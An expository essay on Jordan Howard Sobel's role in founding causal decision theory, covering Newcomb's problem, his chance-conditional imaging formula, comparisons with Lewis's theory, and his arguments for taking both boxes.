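# Jordan Howard Sobel's contributions to causal decision theory

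## What is causal decision theory, and what part did Sobel play in founding it?

Jordan Howard Sobel (1929–2010) was one of the founders of causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities that reflect only what the act would bring about. The theory developed in the 1970s in opposition to evidential decision theory, which uses probabilities of outcomes conditional on the act, so an act's expected value can depend on what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Sobel taught at the University of Toronto from 1969 to 1995. His early papers were mostly on utilitarianism. From 1986 he was often at Uppsala University in Sweden. Rabinowicz (2010), a friend who worked on the same problems, called Uppsala his intellectual "home away from home" in the obituary *In memoriam*.

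### Credence, value and expected value

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. A value is a number that measures how much the agent would like an outcome. To calculate an act's expected value, one lists the ways things might turn out as a partition, which is a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true. One then multiplies the value of each by a probability and adds the products. If someone who cares only about money has credence 0.3 that a ticket will win $100 and credence 0.7 that it will win nothing, the ticket has an expected value of $30. Evidential and causal theorists agree that a rational agent picks an act whose expected value no alternative exceeds, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in the calculation.

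Credence differs from chance, the objective probability of an event. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a coin that the agent knows is biased two to one, without knowing which way. The chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3. If the agent finds both biases equally likely, their credence in heads is 1/2, which matches neither possible chance.

The probabilities in the sum must somehow depend on the act. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the point. A student reasons that if he is going to pass the exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. The mistake is plain: studying makes passing more probable. Richard Jeffrey's remedy, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), was to weight each consequence by its probability given the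 act:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

Here A is the act, the Cᵢ are its possible consequences, and P(Cᵢ | A) is the agent's credence that A and Cᵢ are both true, divided by the agent's credence that A is true. Jeffrey called the result the act's desirability. Passing is more probable given studying than given not studying, so the student should study if the higher probability of passing is worth the effort.

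This is the evidential rule, and it usually gives sensible answers. But conditional credences reflect any evidence that one thing provides for another, whether or not the first influences the second. In Armendt's coin example, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2 before any toss. If the first toss comes up heads, the agent has more reason to think that the coin's bias is towards heads. The credence that the next toss will be heads then rises to 5/9, even though nobody thinks the first toss influenced the second.

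### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the case that turned this gap into a dispute, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that nobody will change the contents of the boxes now.

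| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable, whichever choice the agent makes, and that value goes by dollars. Jeffrey's rule then gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential theorist who applies the rule as it stands takes one box, because doing so has a much higher expected value. With these sums of money, that choice would still have the higher expected value if the predictor were far less reliable, as long as its reliability exceeded 50.05%.

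A causal theorist starts from the fact that the money is already in place. Let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box contains the million. The agent's choice cannot affect whether it does, so p is the same in both calculations. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is $1,000 larger whatever p is. Taking both boxes is also the dominant act, meaning that it is better whether or not the opaque box contains the million.

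The student also had a dominance argument, but it was bad because passing the exam depends on what he does, while the contents of the box do not depend on what the agent does. Armendt describes a procedure, common to all the causal theories, that takes this difference into account. For each way that matters outside the agent's influence might stand, a causal theorist works out what the act would be worth, then averages these values, weighting each by the agent's credence that things stand that way. An evidential theorist can do the same, but with credences conditional on the act as the weights. Where the act is no evidence about matters outside the agent's influence, the two sets of weights are the same, and so are the verdicts. This is why the two camps agree on most ordinary decisions.

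A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the two theories recommend different acts because an act is a sign of something it does not cause. It need not involve a predictor. Armendt uses an example from R. A. Fisher in which (contrary to fact) smoking is harmless, and a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop cancer. He puts the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 units and cancer at −1,000, and supposes that the agent's credence in cancer is 0.74 given smoking and 0.26 given abstaining. Jeffrey's rule yields about −738 for smoking and −260 for abstaining, so by that rule the agent should abstain, though abstaining would do nothing to prevent cancer. If the calculation instead uses the same credence in cancer for both acts, smoking comes out ahead by about 1.8 units, which is the pleasure of the cigarette, discounted slightly because it might disappoint.

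### The founders, from 1969 to 1981

Nozick had presented his puzzle as a conflict between dominance and maximizing expected utility, two principles that both seemed compulsory. Robert Stalnaker seems to have been the first to propose a way of keeping both, in a letter dated 21 May 1972 and published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He suggests replacing the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability of a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if A were done, B would be the case". He points out that an act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing the act.

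Stalnaker also saw that his proposal does not change how people ordinarily learn from evidence. Someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million is not there. If they had taken only one, it would have been sensible to bet that it was there. He thought this was no reason for regret, because a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not the contents of the box.

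Allan Gibbard and William Harper took up Stalnaker's idea and made it public in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1976). It first circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 and came out in a collection in 1978, so later writers use either date. The two kinds are Jeffrey's expected utility, which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and Stalnaker's, which measures how well the act would serve the agent's ends.

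Gibbard and Harper discussed their paper with Sobel, thanked him in it, and drew on his work in ethics. A utilitarian has to say what the consequences of an act are, and they credited a 1971 paper by Sobel on utilitarianism with an analysis of this notion. Roughly, something is a consequence of an act if it would happen if the act were done, and would not happen under at least one alternative. The credit may be misplaced, since Schwarz (2021), in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, looked for the analysis in that paper and could not find it. Still, the credit is some evidence that Gibbard and Harper saw Sobel's utilitarianism as a precursor to their own theory.

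In 1978 Sobel set out his own version in a book-length manuscript, *Probability, Chance and Choice: A Theory of Rational Agency*. Brian Skyrms followed in 1980 with a theory that separates the factors an agent can influence from those the agent cannot. David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* came out in 1981. In the 1988 reprint, Lewis charges the evidential theory with "managing the news". He lists the versions by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms and Sobel, adds his own, and suggests that all of them share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation.

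Going by these dates, Sobel was not the first. Stalnaker had the rule six years earlier, and Gibbard and Harper had a full paper in circulation by 1976. By 1978 Sobel had a developed theory of his own, earlier than either Skyrms's or Lewis's and aimed, as its title suggests, at acts whose outcomes are a matter of chance. It is hard to tell from a line of acknowledgement how much he owed to his talks with Gibbard and Harper, or how much they owed to him.

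### The manuscript and the book

Sobel never published *Probability, Chance and Choice*, and its date is slightly uncertain. Sobel (1985), in *Circumstances and dominance in a causal decision theory*, lists it as a 1978 working paper revised in September 1979. Rabinowicz, who directs readers to the copy on Sobel's website, dates the revision to 1980. Both dates could be right if Sobel revised it twice.

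The fact that the manuscript stayed unpublished mattered more than its date. Sobel's first journal article setting out his theory appears to be one in the Swedish journal *Theoria* in 1983, two years after Lewis's paper was published. Until then, readers without a copy of the manuscript had to rely on Lewis's account of it, and Lewis thought the differences between the theories fairly minor. In 1986, Armendt counted four versions of causal decision theory, including Sobel's, and referred readers to Lewis for a description of all four. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), Armendt had named Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms and Lewis, but not Sobel. The omission may mean little, since an abstract is short, but one would expect it when a theory is known mostly at second hand.

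Sweden was something of an exception. Rabinowicz began a long correspondence with Sobel about causal decision theory in the early 1980s. Rabinowicz's *Two Causal Decision Theories: Lewis vs Sobel* (1982), published in a volume at Uppsala, compares the two theories over more than twenty pages, so he evidently thought they differed in more than emphasis.

The effect on Sobel's standing has lasted. In its history of the theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the formulas of Stalnaker, Skyrms and Lewis but omits Sobel's. It mentions him later, under objections, for his argument that one should take both boxes even when the predictor is certain to be right. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* counts Sobel among the "founding fathers", but cites him by publications of 1986 and 1994. A reader going by those dates would think Sobel was refining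 Lewis's theory, when in fact Lewis was responding to Sobel's. Rabinowicz ranks Sobel's version with those of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Skyrms, and calls it "unsurpassed". He was a friend writing an obituary, but he had also studied the manuscript closely when few others had.

Most readers now meet the theory in Sobel's *Taking Chances* (1994), a collection of sixteen essays in four parts. The first part is a single chapter on what Sobel calls world Bayesianism, the idea that an act's expected value is a weighted average of the agent's values for its possible total outcomes. The second has six chapters on problems for evidential decision theory, including Newcomb's problem, its relation to the prisoners' dilemma, and infallible predictors. The third has five chapters on causal decision theory itself, including Sobel's definition of expected value and his work on the stability of decisions.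 The last four chapters are about games between agents who all maximize expected value in the causal sense. The essays span two decades. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Jordan Howard Sobel* dates the oldest, on the need for coercion, to 1972, and one on "hyperrational" games to 1992.

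## How does Sobel value an act when its outcome is a matter of chance?

Stalnaker's rule, in the form that Gibbard and Harper gave it, weights each possible outcome of an act by the agent's credence that the act would lead to it:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Oᵢ) × V(Oᵢ)

Here A is the act, the Oᵢ are the possible outcomes, V(Oᵢ) is the agent's value for each, and "A □→ Oᵢ" is the counterfactual "if A were done, Oᵢ would result". The rule suits Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the opaque box determine the outcome of each choice. But it works only if each act has an outcome it would definitely lead to, whether or not the agent knows which. When the outcome is a matter of chance, there may be no such outcome.

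Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on a coin, and will toss the coin only if the agent accepts. Heads wins $30 and tails loses $20. A natural view is that if the agent bet, the coin might land heads and might land tails, so it is false that it would land heads and false that it would land tails. An agent who holds this view has credence 0 in both counterfactuals, so the bet is worth 0 × $30 + 0 × (−$20) = $0, the same as declining.

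The payoffs no longer appear in the sum, so the result would be zero however bad the bet was. Gallow's example is a $1 bet on a coin toss that costs $100 to enter. The agent will lose either $99 or $100, yet the bet's value under the formula is zero, so taking it is permitted.

One can keep the formula by insisting that one of the two counterfactuals is true, even though nobody can find out which. This requires believing that there are facts about how untossed coins would have landed. Lewis rejected such facts, and Sobel's theory does not depend on them.

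### The chance conditional

In *Notes on decision theory* (1986), Sobel replaced the "would" conditional with a chance conditional of the form "if A were the case, then C might be the case, with a chance of x". When x is 1, C would be the case, and when x is 0, it would not, so the older counterfactuals are special cases of the chance conditional.

Sobel applies this conditional to possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way for everything to be, past and future included. For each world wᵢ and act A, there are chances with which various worlds might result if A were done in wᵢ. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, reports that Sobel called these the "tendencies" of a world. Write T(wᵢ, A, wⱼ) for the chance that wⱼ would result. The agent does not know which world is actual, so the probability of wⱼ on the supposition of A is an average over all the worlds that might be:

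Pᴬ(wⱼ) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ) × T(wᵢ, A, wⱼ)

This is imaging. Supposing A moves each world's probability to the worlds that might result if A were done there, in proportion to their chances. The expected value of the act is then a weighted average of the values of worlds:

U(A) = Σⱼ Pᴬ(wⱼ) × V(wⱼ)

To apply this to the bet, suppose that the agent has credence 0.8 that the coin is fair and 0.2 that its chance of heads is only 1/4, and cares about nothing but the money. The worlds that might result from betting fall into four groups:

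| If the agent bets | Weight | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, heads | 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.40 | $30 | $12.00 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.40 | −$20 | −$8.00 |
| Biased coin, heads | 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 | $30 | $1.50 |
| Biased coin, tails | 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15 | −$20 | −$3.00 |

The products add up to $2.50, so the agent should bet. Equivalently, the bet is worth $5 if the coin is fair and −$7.50 if it is biased, and 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × (−$7.50) = $2.50.

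Imaging keeps the credences at 0.8 and 0.2, because betting would not change the coin. Conditioning on the bet can change them. Suppose the agent knows that people with biased coins easily talk them into bets, so their credence that the coin is fair, given that they bet, is only 0.5. The evidential rule then values the bet at 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × (−$7.50) = −$1.25, and the agent declines, although Sobel's formula still values the bet at $2.50.

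### Why worlds have the values

Stalnaker's formula assigns values to outcomes, while Sobel's assigns them to whole worlds. Sobel calls this "world Bayesianism" in the first chapter of *Taking Chances*. A description such as "wins $30" omits things the agent may care about, such as whether the other person could afford to lose, whereas a world includes everything. Most contemporary authors take a similar approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. They count any fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent as part of a consequence. For consequences other than money, that technically means describing the entire world.

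This bears on a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that offers a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If only sums of money have values, no assignment of values fits both choices. The first requires 0.11 × V($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × V($5 million) + 0.01 × V($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

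If values attach to whole worlds, getting nothing after turning down a certain million can be worse than getting nothing when that was likely all along. Suppose the values are 10 for $1 million, 12 for $5 million, 0 for getting nothing when that was likely, and −20 for getting nothing after turning down the certain million. The certain million then has an expected value of 10, compared with 9.9 for the first gamble. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million has an expected value of 1.2, compared with 1.1 for the chance of $1 million, so both popular choices maximize expected value.

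The drawback is that the theory now rules out very little, since anyone who draws enough distinctions between worlds can make almost any set of choices look consistent. The agent is constrained somewhat by having to carry the same values into other decisions, so someone who really puts that disappointment at −20 should give up a good deal elsewhere to avoid it. But the theory gives no standard for which distinctions it is reasonable to care about. This approach also does not favour causal over evidential theory, since an evidential theorist can value worlds in the same way.

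### Lewis's formula and Sobel's

Lewis's version of the theory averages over dependency hypotheses, which are complete propositions about how what the agent cares about depends causally on the agent's acts:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × V(A & Kᵢ)

V(A & Kᵢ) is a desirability in Jeffrey's sense, here an average over the worlds where A and Kᵢ are both true. The coin bet has two hypotheses, one for each possible chance of heads. Betting has a desirability of $5 under the first and −$7.50 under the second, so Lewis's formula also gives $2.50.

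Gallow proves that the two formulas agree under certain conditions. For each act there must be a definite fact about what the chances would be, and Sobel's tendencies must equal those chances. The agent must also have no evidence about the future that bypasses the chances, such as a tip from a fortune-teller. The formulas then agree because the act has no influence over which dependency hypothesis is true, so imaging never moves probability from one hypothesis to another. Within each hypothesis, imaging spreads probability according to the chances, and the agent's conditional credences match those chances. The two sums therefore have the same weights. If every chance is also 0 or 1, both formulas reduce to Stalnaker's. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Sobel wrote that the differences between Lewis's theory and his own were not great.

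Sobel's and Lewis's theories differ when one of the conditions fails. The philosopher James Joyce, whose 1999 theory uses the same formula as Sobel's, doubted that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually have. Joyce says there is no fact about how likely she would be to grow up to be a dentist, because nothing in the actual facts makes one figure reasonable. If he is right, no hypothesis that specifies the chances is true, and Lewis's formula has nothing to average over. Lewis saw that the two theories would differ here, but wrote "let us cross that bridge if we come to it".

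Sobel's formula still works here if something supplies the weights, and Joyce gives limits for them. If an agent is 60% confident that an outcome's chance would be 1/2, and 40% confident that it would have no definite chance, Joyce's condition requires only that the outcome's probability on the supposition of the act lie between 0.3 and 0.7. So the formula covers more cases than Lewis's, but only by treating imaging as basic. This raises the question of what the x in "with a chance of x" measures when the outcome would have no definite chance.

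### Rabinowicz, Listwa and centering

In *Two Causal Decision Theories*, Rabinowicz found a conflict among three assumptions that he took Lewis to hold:

- Every act is compatible with every dependency hypothesis.
- A world's image is sometimes "blurred", meaning that it is spread over several worlds.
- If the agent does A anyway, supposing A changes nothing, so the world's image is just that world. This is called centering.

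A bet on a fair coin shows why the assumptions conflict. In a world where the agent declines the bet, the image on the supposition of betting is half heads and half tails. By the first assumption, the same dependency hypothesis is true in some world where the agent does bet. If the coin lands heads there, then by centering the image of that world is the world itself, with heads certain. The two images differ, although worlds with the same dependency hypothesis should have the same image.

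This is a serious problem for Lewis's formula, because V(A & K) is an average over worlds where A and K are both true, and if there are none, the formula gives the act no value. Sobel's formula doesn't use that average. Lewis replied in a postscript that he accepted centering for ordinary counterfactuals but not for images. In a world where the agent bets and wins, it is true that they would win if they bet, but the chance of winning was still one half, so the image stays blurred. This reply restores consistency. Lewis conceded another of Rabinowicz's objections. He had equated his dependency hypotheses with classes of worlds that share all their tendencies, but his hypotheses covered only what the agent cares about, while tendencies cover everything. He called this a clear mistake, though a harmless one, because he could have used the more complete hypotheses throughout.

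In *Letters from long ago*, a paper for a volume in Sobel's honour, Rabinowicz (2009) defends centering for chances themselves, arguing that the chances in the formula should reflect events after the choice as well as before it. If an act turns out badly through an event that was very unlikely at the time, the act's utility in the actual world could still be high on the usual view, but on the centered view it is negative, because the event happened and so has a centered chance of one. He admits that centered chances are hard to define precisely, and says that they alter practical advice only in rather peculiar cases. In the coin bet, for example, each world where the agent bets now keeps its own result, but the agent expects those results in proportion to the ordinary chances, so the total is still $2.50.

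A peculiar case needs something like foreknowledge. Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, describes one that he owes to Arif Ahmed. Armour improves a soldier's chance of surviving a battle, but an oracle that is never wrong has announced that the soldier will either go without armour and survive or wear it and die. Suppose that the chance of survival is 0.9 with armour and 0.5 without, that the soldier has credence 0.5 in wearing it, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. The formulas then give:

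| | Wear armour | Go without |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's formula, ordinary chances | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sobel's formula, centered chances | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Lewis's formula | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the worlds where the soldier wears armour and dies add nothing to the value of wearing it, and the other worlds add 0.5 × 0.9, for a total of 0.45. The worlds where the soldier goes without armour and survives add 0.5 × 1 to the value of going without, and the other worlds add 0.5 × 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Centering therefore reverses the ranking that Sobel's formula gives with ordinary chances.

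Bradley doubts that the case is possible as described. He argues that if the oracle really has access to the future, the soldier should conclude that the chance of surviving in armour is zero, and then the formulas no longer favour different acts. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, quotes Lewis's remark that such cases are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and thinks that some of them are really problems about how to suppose an act. That fits the first two rows of the table, which differ only in their suppositions about what would happen.

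Listwa takes up Rabinowicz's objection to Lewis in *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018). He gives a new example in which Lewis's formula yields no recommendation, and argues that such failures are more common than Rabinowicz had recognized. They occur in decisions with what Listwa calls counterfactual asymmetries. Listwa attributes them to Lewis's use of conditional credences within each hypothesis, which treats the agent as a producer of evidence, much as evidential decision theory does. Imaging is based on what the act would bring about, and Listwa concludes that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging.

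Lewis's answer to the worry about missing values was that a rational agent is never certain enough of anything to give an act zero probability under some hypothesis. This helps when the combination of act and hypothesis is merely very unlikely, but an impossible combination has zero probability however cautious the agent is. The conditional credences still cause no problems in ordinary cases. As Bradley shows, an act's causal and evidential values are the same once the agent knows the chances. Listwa's argument is therefore a good reason to treat Sobel's formula as the more general one, but little reason to expect different advice in everyday decisions.

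### Using the theory without listing worlds

Nobody can list whole worlds when making a decision. People use tables with a few columns, like the one for Newcomb's problem, and a theory defined on worlds has to explain when such tables can be trusted. In 1989 Sobel proved two partition theorems for this purpose. The first says that an act's expected value is the weighted average of its values in conjunction with each of a set of circumstances:

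U(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) × U(A & Cᵢ)

This holds only for partitions of a certain kind, roughly those whose circumstances the act cannot influence. The second theorem holds for any partition, but it uses the act's value conditional on each circumstance:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) × U(A given Cᵢ)

The example of the student who argued himself out of studying shows the difference. Suppose he would pass if he studied and fail if he did not. Passing is worth 10, and studying lowers the value of the outcome by 1. His credence that he will study is 0.5, so his credence that he will pass is also 0.5. If he wrongly applies the first theorem to the partition of passing and failing, he values studying at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4 and not studying at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

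The second theorem handles the same partition correctly. Given that he will pass, he is in a world where he studies and would fail if he did not. Not studying is therefore worth 0 given that he will pass, even though passing without studying would be worth 10. It is also worth 0 given that he will fail. Studying is worth 9 in both cases, so it is the better choice.

Sobel thought the first theorem was more useful in applications and the second more interesting for the theory's foundations. This seems right. The first justifies the simple tables, as long as one checks that the act does not influence the circumstances in the columns. The second always holds, but to use it one must already have worked out what the act would lead to in each circumstance.

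### Must the value come from a causal consequence?

In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz sets chance aside for simplicity and examines a further, troublesome clause in Sobel's explanation of his conditional. For Sobel, "if A were done, B would be the case" is true if either B is true and would remain true if A were done, or B is false but would be true as a causal consequence of A.

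Sobel's words "as a causal consequence" can seem to help with a case that Schwarz discusses, from a paper by Cian Dorr. Frank has spent his life defending the claim that a certain deterministic system of laws is true. The claim is correct, and Frank is fairly sure that he will not give $1,000 to charity. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank did give the money, the actual laws would have been slightly violated. His life's work would then have been a mistake, so Stalnaker's formula counts heavily against the gift. Sobel's clause removes the problem, because giving the money would not cause the laws to be different.

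But closely related problems remain even with the clause. Suppose Frank must affirm or deny the laws to Tim, who will believe whatever Frank says, and Frank wants Tim's belief to be true. If Frank denied the laws, they would be false, and his denial would cause Tim to have a true belief. So Frank should deny laws he knows to be true. And if Frank simply values speaking the truth, a formula that counts only causal consequences leaves this out, because the truth of a statement is not an effect of making it.

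Sobel's own formula uses whole worlds, so it takes account of what Frank values, but this raises the question of whether a whole world can be a causal consequence of an act when much of it happened beforehand. If it can't, the only worlds that count towards an act's value are those where the agent actually does it. Schwarz illustrates the result with an agent who must choose between $0.50 and $1.00 and has credence 0.1 that they will take the dollar. The dollar gets a value of 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.10 and the fifty cents gets 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 (Schwarz prints 0.4), which absurdly implies that the agent should take the smaller sum.

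Schwarz turns this into a general dilemma. If the clause excludes any world that would result from the act and that has positive credence, the weights add up to less than 1. This pulls the act's value towards zero, so good acts look worse than they are and bad acts look better. If the clause excludes nothing, it is redundant, and the theory is Stalnaker's with an allowance for chance.

The dilemma seems sound, but the second horn is only a small problem for Sobel. The tendencies in his theory are probability distributions, so the weights in the imaging formula always add up to 1, and a clause that made them add up to less would contradict the rest of the theory. Schwarz himself suspects that Sobel meant the clause only to indicate which ordinary reading of the conditional he had in mind, and did not notice that it strengthened the conditional.

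Gallow also reads Sobel this way, in a reply to Hedden. Hedden argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that a theory based on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory "properly so called", and is better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw a rock too, which takes some effort, yours will deflect theirs and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whatever you do, so you have no reason to throw.

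Gallow answers that the founders of causal decision theory meant an agent to consider what the choice makes a difference to, not everything the act causes. Nearly all of them, including Sobel, expressed this with counterfactuals. Sobel's formula gives the right answer about the window, because the window breaks in every world that might result from either act, and throwing only adds the effort. The troublesome clause causes no problem here, because its first part covers a window that would break anyway. Gallow also points out that one of Hedden's suggestions for chancy cases is to use imaging, as Sobel and Joyce do. Hedden's remaining disagreement with Sobel is over whether to call the theory "causal".

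## Why did Sobel hold that both boxes should be taken?

Sobel's formula for expected value favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because neither choice would change the contents of the opaque box. That does not settle which choice is rational, since anyone convinced that taking one box is right will treat the result as a reason to reject the formula. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* lists the ways philosophers had responded to such problems. Some dismissed them as incoherent or irrelevant. Some argued that evidential theory, properly applied or slightly revised, recommends both boxes after all. Others insisted on taking just one box, a response Sobel called "stonewalling".

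An argument against the stonewallers cannot simply assume causal decision theory. Sobel's basic reason for taking both boxes is that a choice matters for what it achieves, not for what it indicates. Dominance makes this easy to see in Newcomb's problem, but the reason does not depend on dominance. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), Sobel argued that causal and evidential decision theory also conflict in some problems where no act is dominant.

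### Infallible predictors

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fifth chapter of *Taking Chances* holds that the character of Newcomb's problem doesn't change when the agent is certain that the prediction is right. An agent who takes one box and gets $1,000,000 would still have got $1,001,000 by taking both. Some philosophers think instead that certainty makes one box plainly the rational choice, because the agent then knows that taking one box will yield $1,000,000 and taking both will yield $1,000.

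You can consistently be certain that a prediction is right and think that a different choice would have made it wrong, because the second belief is about what would have happened if you had chosen differently. For example, you may be certain that a friend has correctly guessed which coat you will wear today, and still accept that the guess would be wrong if you wore the other one.

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) agrees that certainty should make no difference to the choice, and attributes the contrary intuition to a well-documented cognitive illusion. Ahmed defends evidential theory, so his agreement does not favour taking both boxes. Someone who would take both boxes when the predictor is 99% reliable has no reason to switch at 100%, but someone who thinks taking one box is obviously right at 100% has no reason to switch at 99% either.

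Terence Horgan's 1981 objection is more fundamental, because it concerns the counterfactuals themselves. People sometimes reason backwards from a supposed event to what must have led up to it. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone who always insists on eight hours' sleep. It seems true that if they had got up two hours earlier, they would have gone to bed two hours earlier. Philosophers call such conditionals "backtracking", and Horgan thought they were the right ones to use in Newcomb's problem. On his reading, if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. With conditionals of this kind, Sobel's formula would recommend taking one box.

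Causal theorists instead hold the past fixed when they interpret the conditional. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues against taking both boxes but allows them to stipulate this reading. However, stipulating what a conditional means does not show that a rational agent should rely on it.

In *Critical Notice*, a review of Sobel's *Puzzles for the Will* (1998), Fischer (2001) argues for taking both boxes without using counterfactuals. An agent can only do things that continue the actual past. If the million is already in the opaque box, it is there in every continuation open to the agent, and the best one is to take both boxes. Taking both is also best if the opaque box is empty. Sobel shared Fischer's conclusion for a predictor who is never in fact wrong. However, an evidential theorist can agree that nobody can change the past and still deny that this settles what to choose when the choice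 is evidence about what the past was.

Fischer's argument also assumes that the agent could take one box or both, whatever the prediction was. This assumption fails if the predictor cannot be wrong, because only the predicted choice is then possible. Fischer thinks that it is rational to take one box in this case, a view that Sobel called "doubly strange". Sobel argued that an agent who is sure that only one act is possible has no decision to make. He imagined someone who faces two doors with prizes behind them and is sure that one is sealed shut. That person can wonder which door will open and hope that it leads to the better prize, but cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Sobel added that, under Fischer's own principle, whatever the agent does is rational by default because nothing else was possible, so the principle cannot favour taking one box.

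Fischer replies that an agent can make a choice even when only one act is possible. The agent does not know which act is impossible, can still weigh the reasons for each, and is much better off in the world where they take one box. But that last point shows only that taking one box would be better news, which a causal theorist does not count as a reason for doing it. Sobel's position seems more consistent for a causal theorist, though it limits his case for two boxes to agents who think that both choices are open to them.

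### Kent Bach's argument for one box

In 1987 the philosopher Kent Bach published what he called a "$1,000,000 solution" to Newcomb's problem. He mocked two-boxers who admit that one-boxers nearly always get the million and then complain that rational people do worse. "Evidently they would rather be right than rich", he wrote. Bach thought that a solution needs an argument that seems irrefutable and is likely to earn the person who uses it at least $1,000,000. No argument for taking both boxes passes this test, because a good predictor will foresee that the agent will act on it and will therefore leave the opaque box empty.

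In *Kent Bach on Good Arguments* (1989), Sobel replied that Bach had given reasons to think that no argument for both boxes meets his standard, but none to think that any argument for one box does. By Bach's own account, any argument for one box works as long as the predictor foresaw that the agent would use it. An agent who takes one box because it is Tuesday can therefore expect the million as confidently as one who has a subtle proof, so the fact that an argument works does not show that it is good. Bach still needed an argument for one box that seems irrefutable, and Sobel pointed out that Bach had not addressed whether there is one.

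Sobel said that most two-boxers think every argument for taking one box contains an error that is obvious once the argument is clear, though they rarely say so. He thought all two-boxers believe that Newcomb's problem has no solution in Bach's sense. He also suspected that an argument "works" for Bach if using it would be evidence of a large payoff. If so, Bach's standard assumes the evidential view that two-boxers reject.

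This is a good answer to Bach, but it shows only that he had not established the case for taking one box, and it leaves open whether anyone could.

### Maximizing and prospering

This exchange rests on a contrast between maximizing expected value and prospering, or ending up well off, which gives the seventh chapter of *Taking Chances* its title. In his reply to Bach, Sobel accepted that a person can do one without the other, since he thought that the right argument in Newcomb's problem does not go with riches. He contrasted this with the view he found, or seemed to find, in the philosopher David Gauthier's work, that a particular choice is rational if the argument for it works.

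One-boxers ask two-boxers why they are not rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) answers that two-boxers never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it. The million was either in the box or not, and in both cases they took all the money available to them.

Wells develops this answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but the million now depends on whether a reliable observer judged that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose a blue-eyed agent always takes one box and a green-eyed agent always takes both. The blue-eyed agent ends up much richer, though leaving the $1,000 behind was clearly a mistake. Wells says Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are richer because they tend to have the kind of brain the predictor rewards.

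An evidential theorist could object that the choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about whether the agent has that kind of brain, whereas agents in Bluecomb already know their eye colour. This difference does explain why evidential theory recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb. But it does not save the argument from riches, which depends only on how much money each group makes.

Wells describes another case where the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and must pay a fee to choose without looking. Evidential theorists know they would take both boxes after looking, whatever they saw. Since that would be bad news about the prediction, they would rather pay. If the predictor is 90% reliable, they will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. They still end up richer on average than causal theorists. Someone who looked for free and then took only the opaque box, even if it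 was empty, would be richer still, though nobody thinks taking only an empty box is rational.

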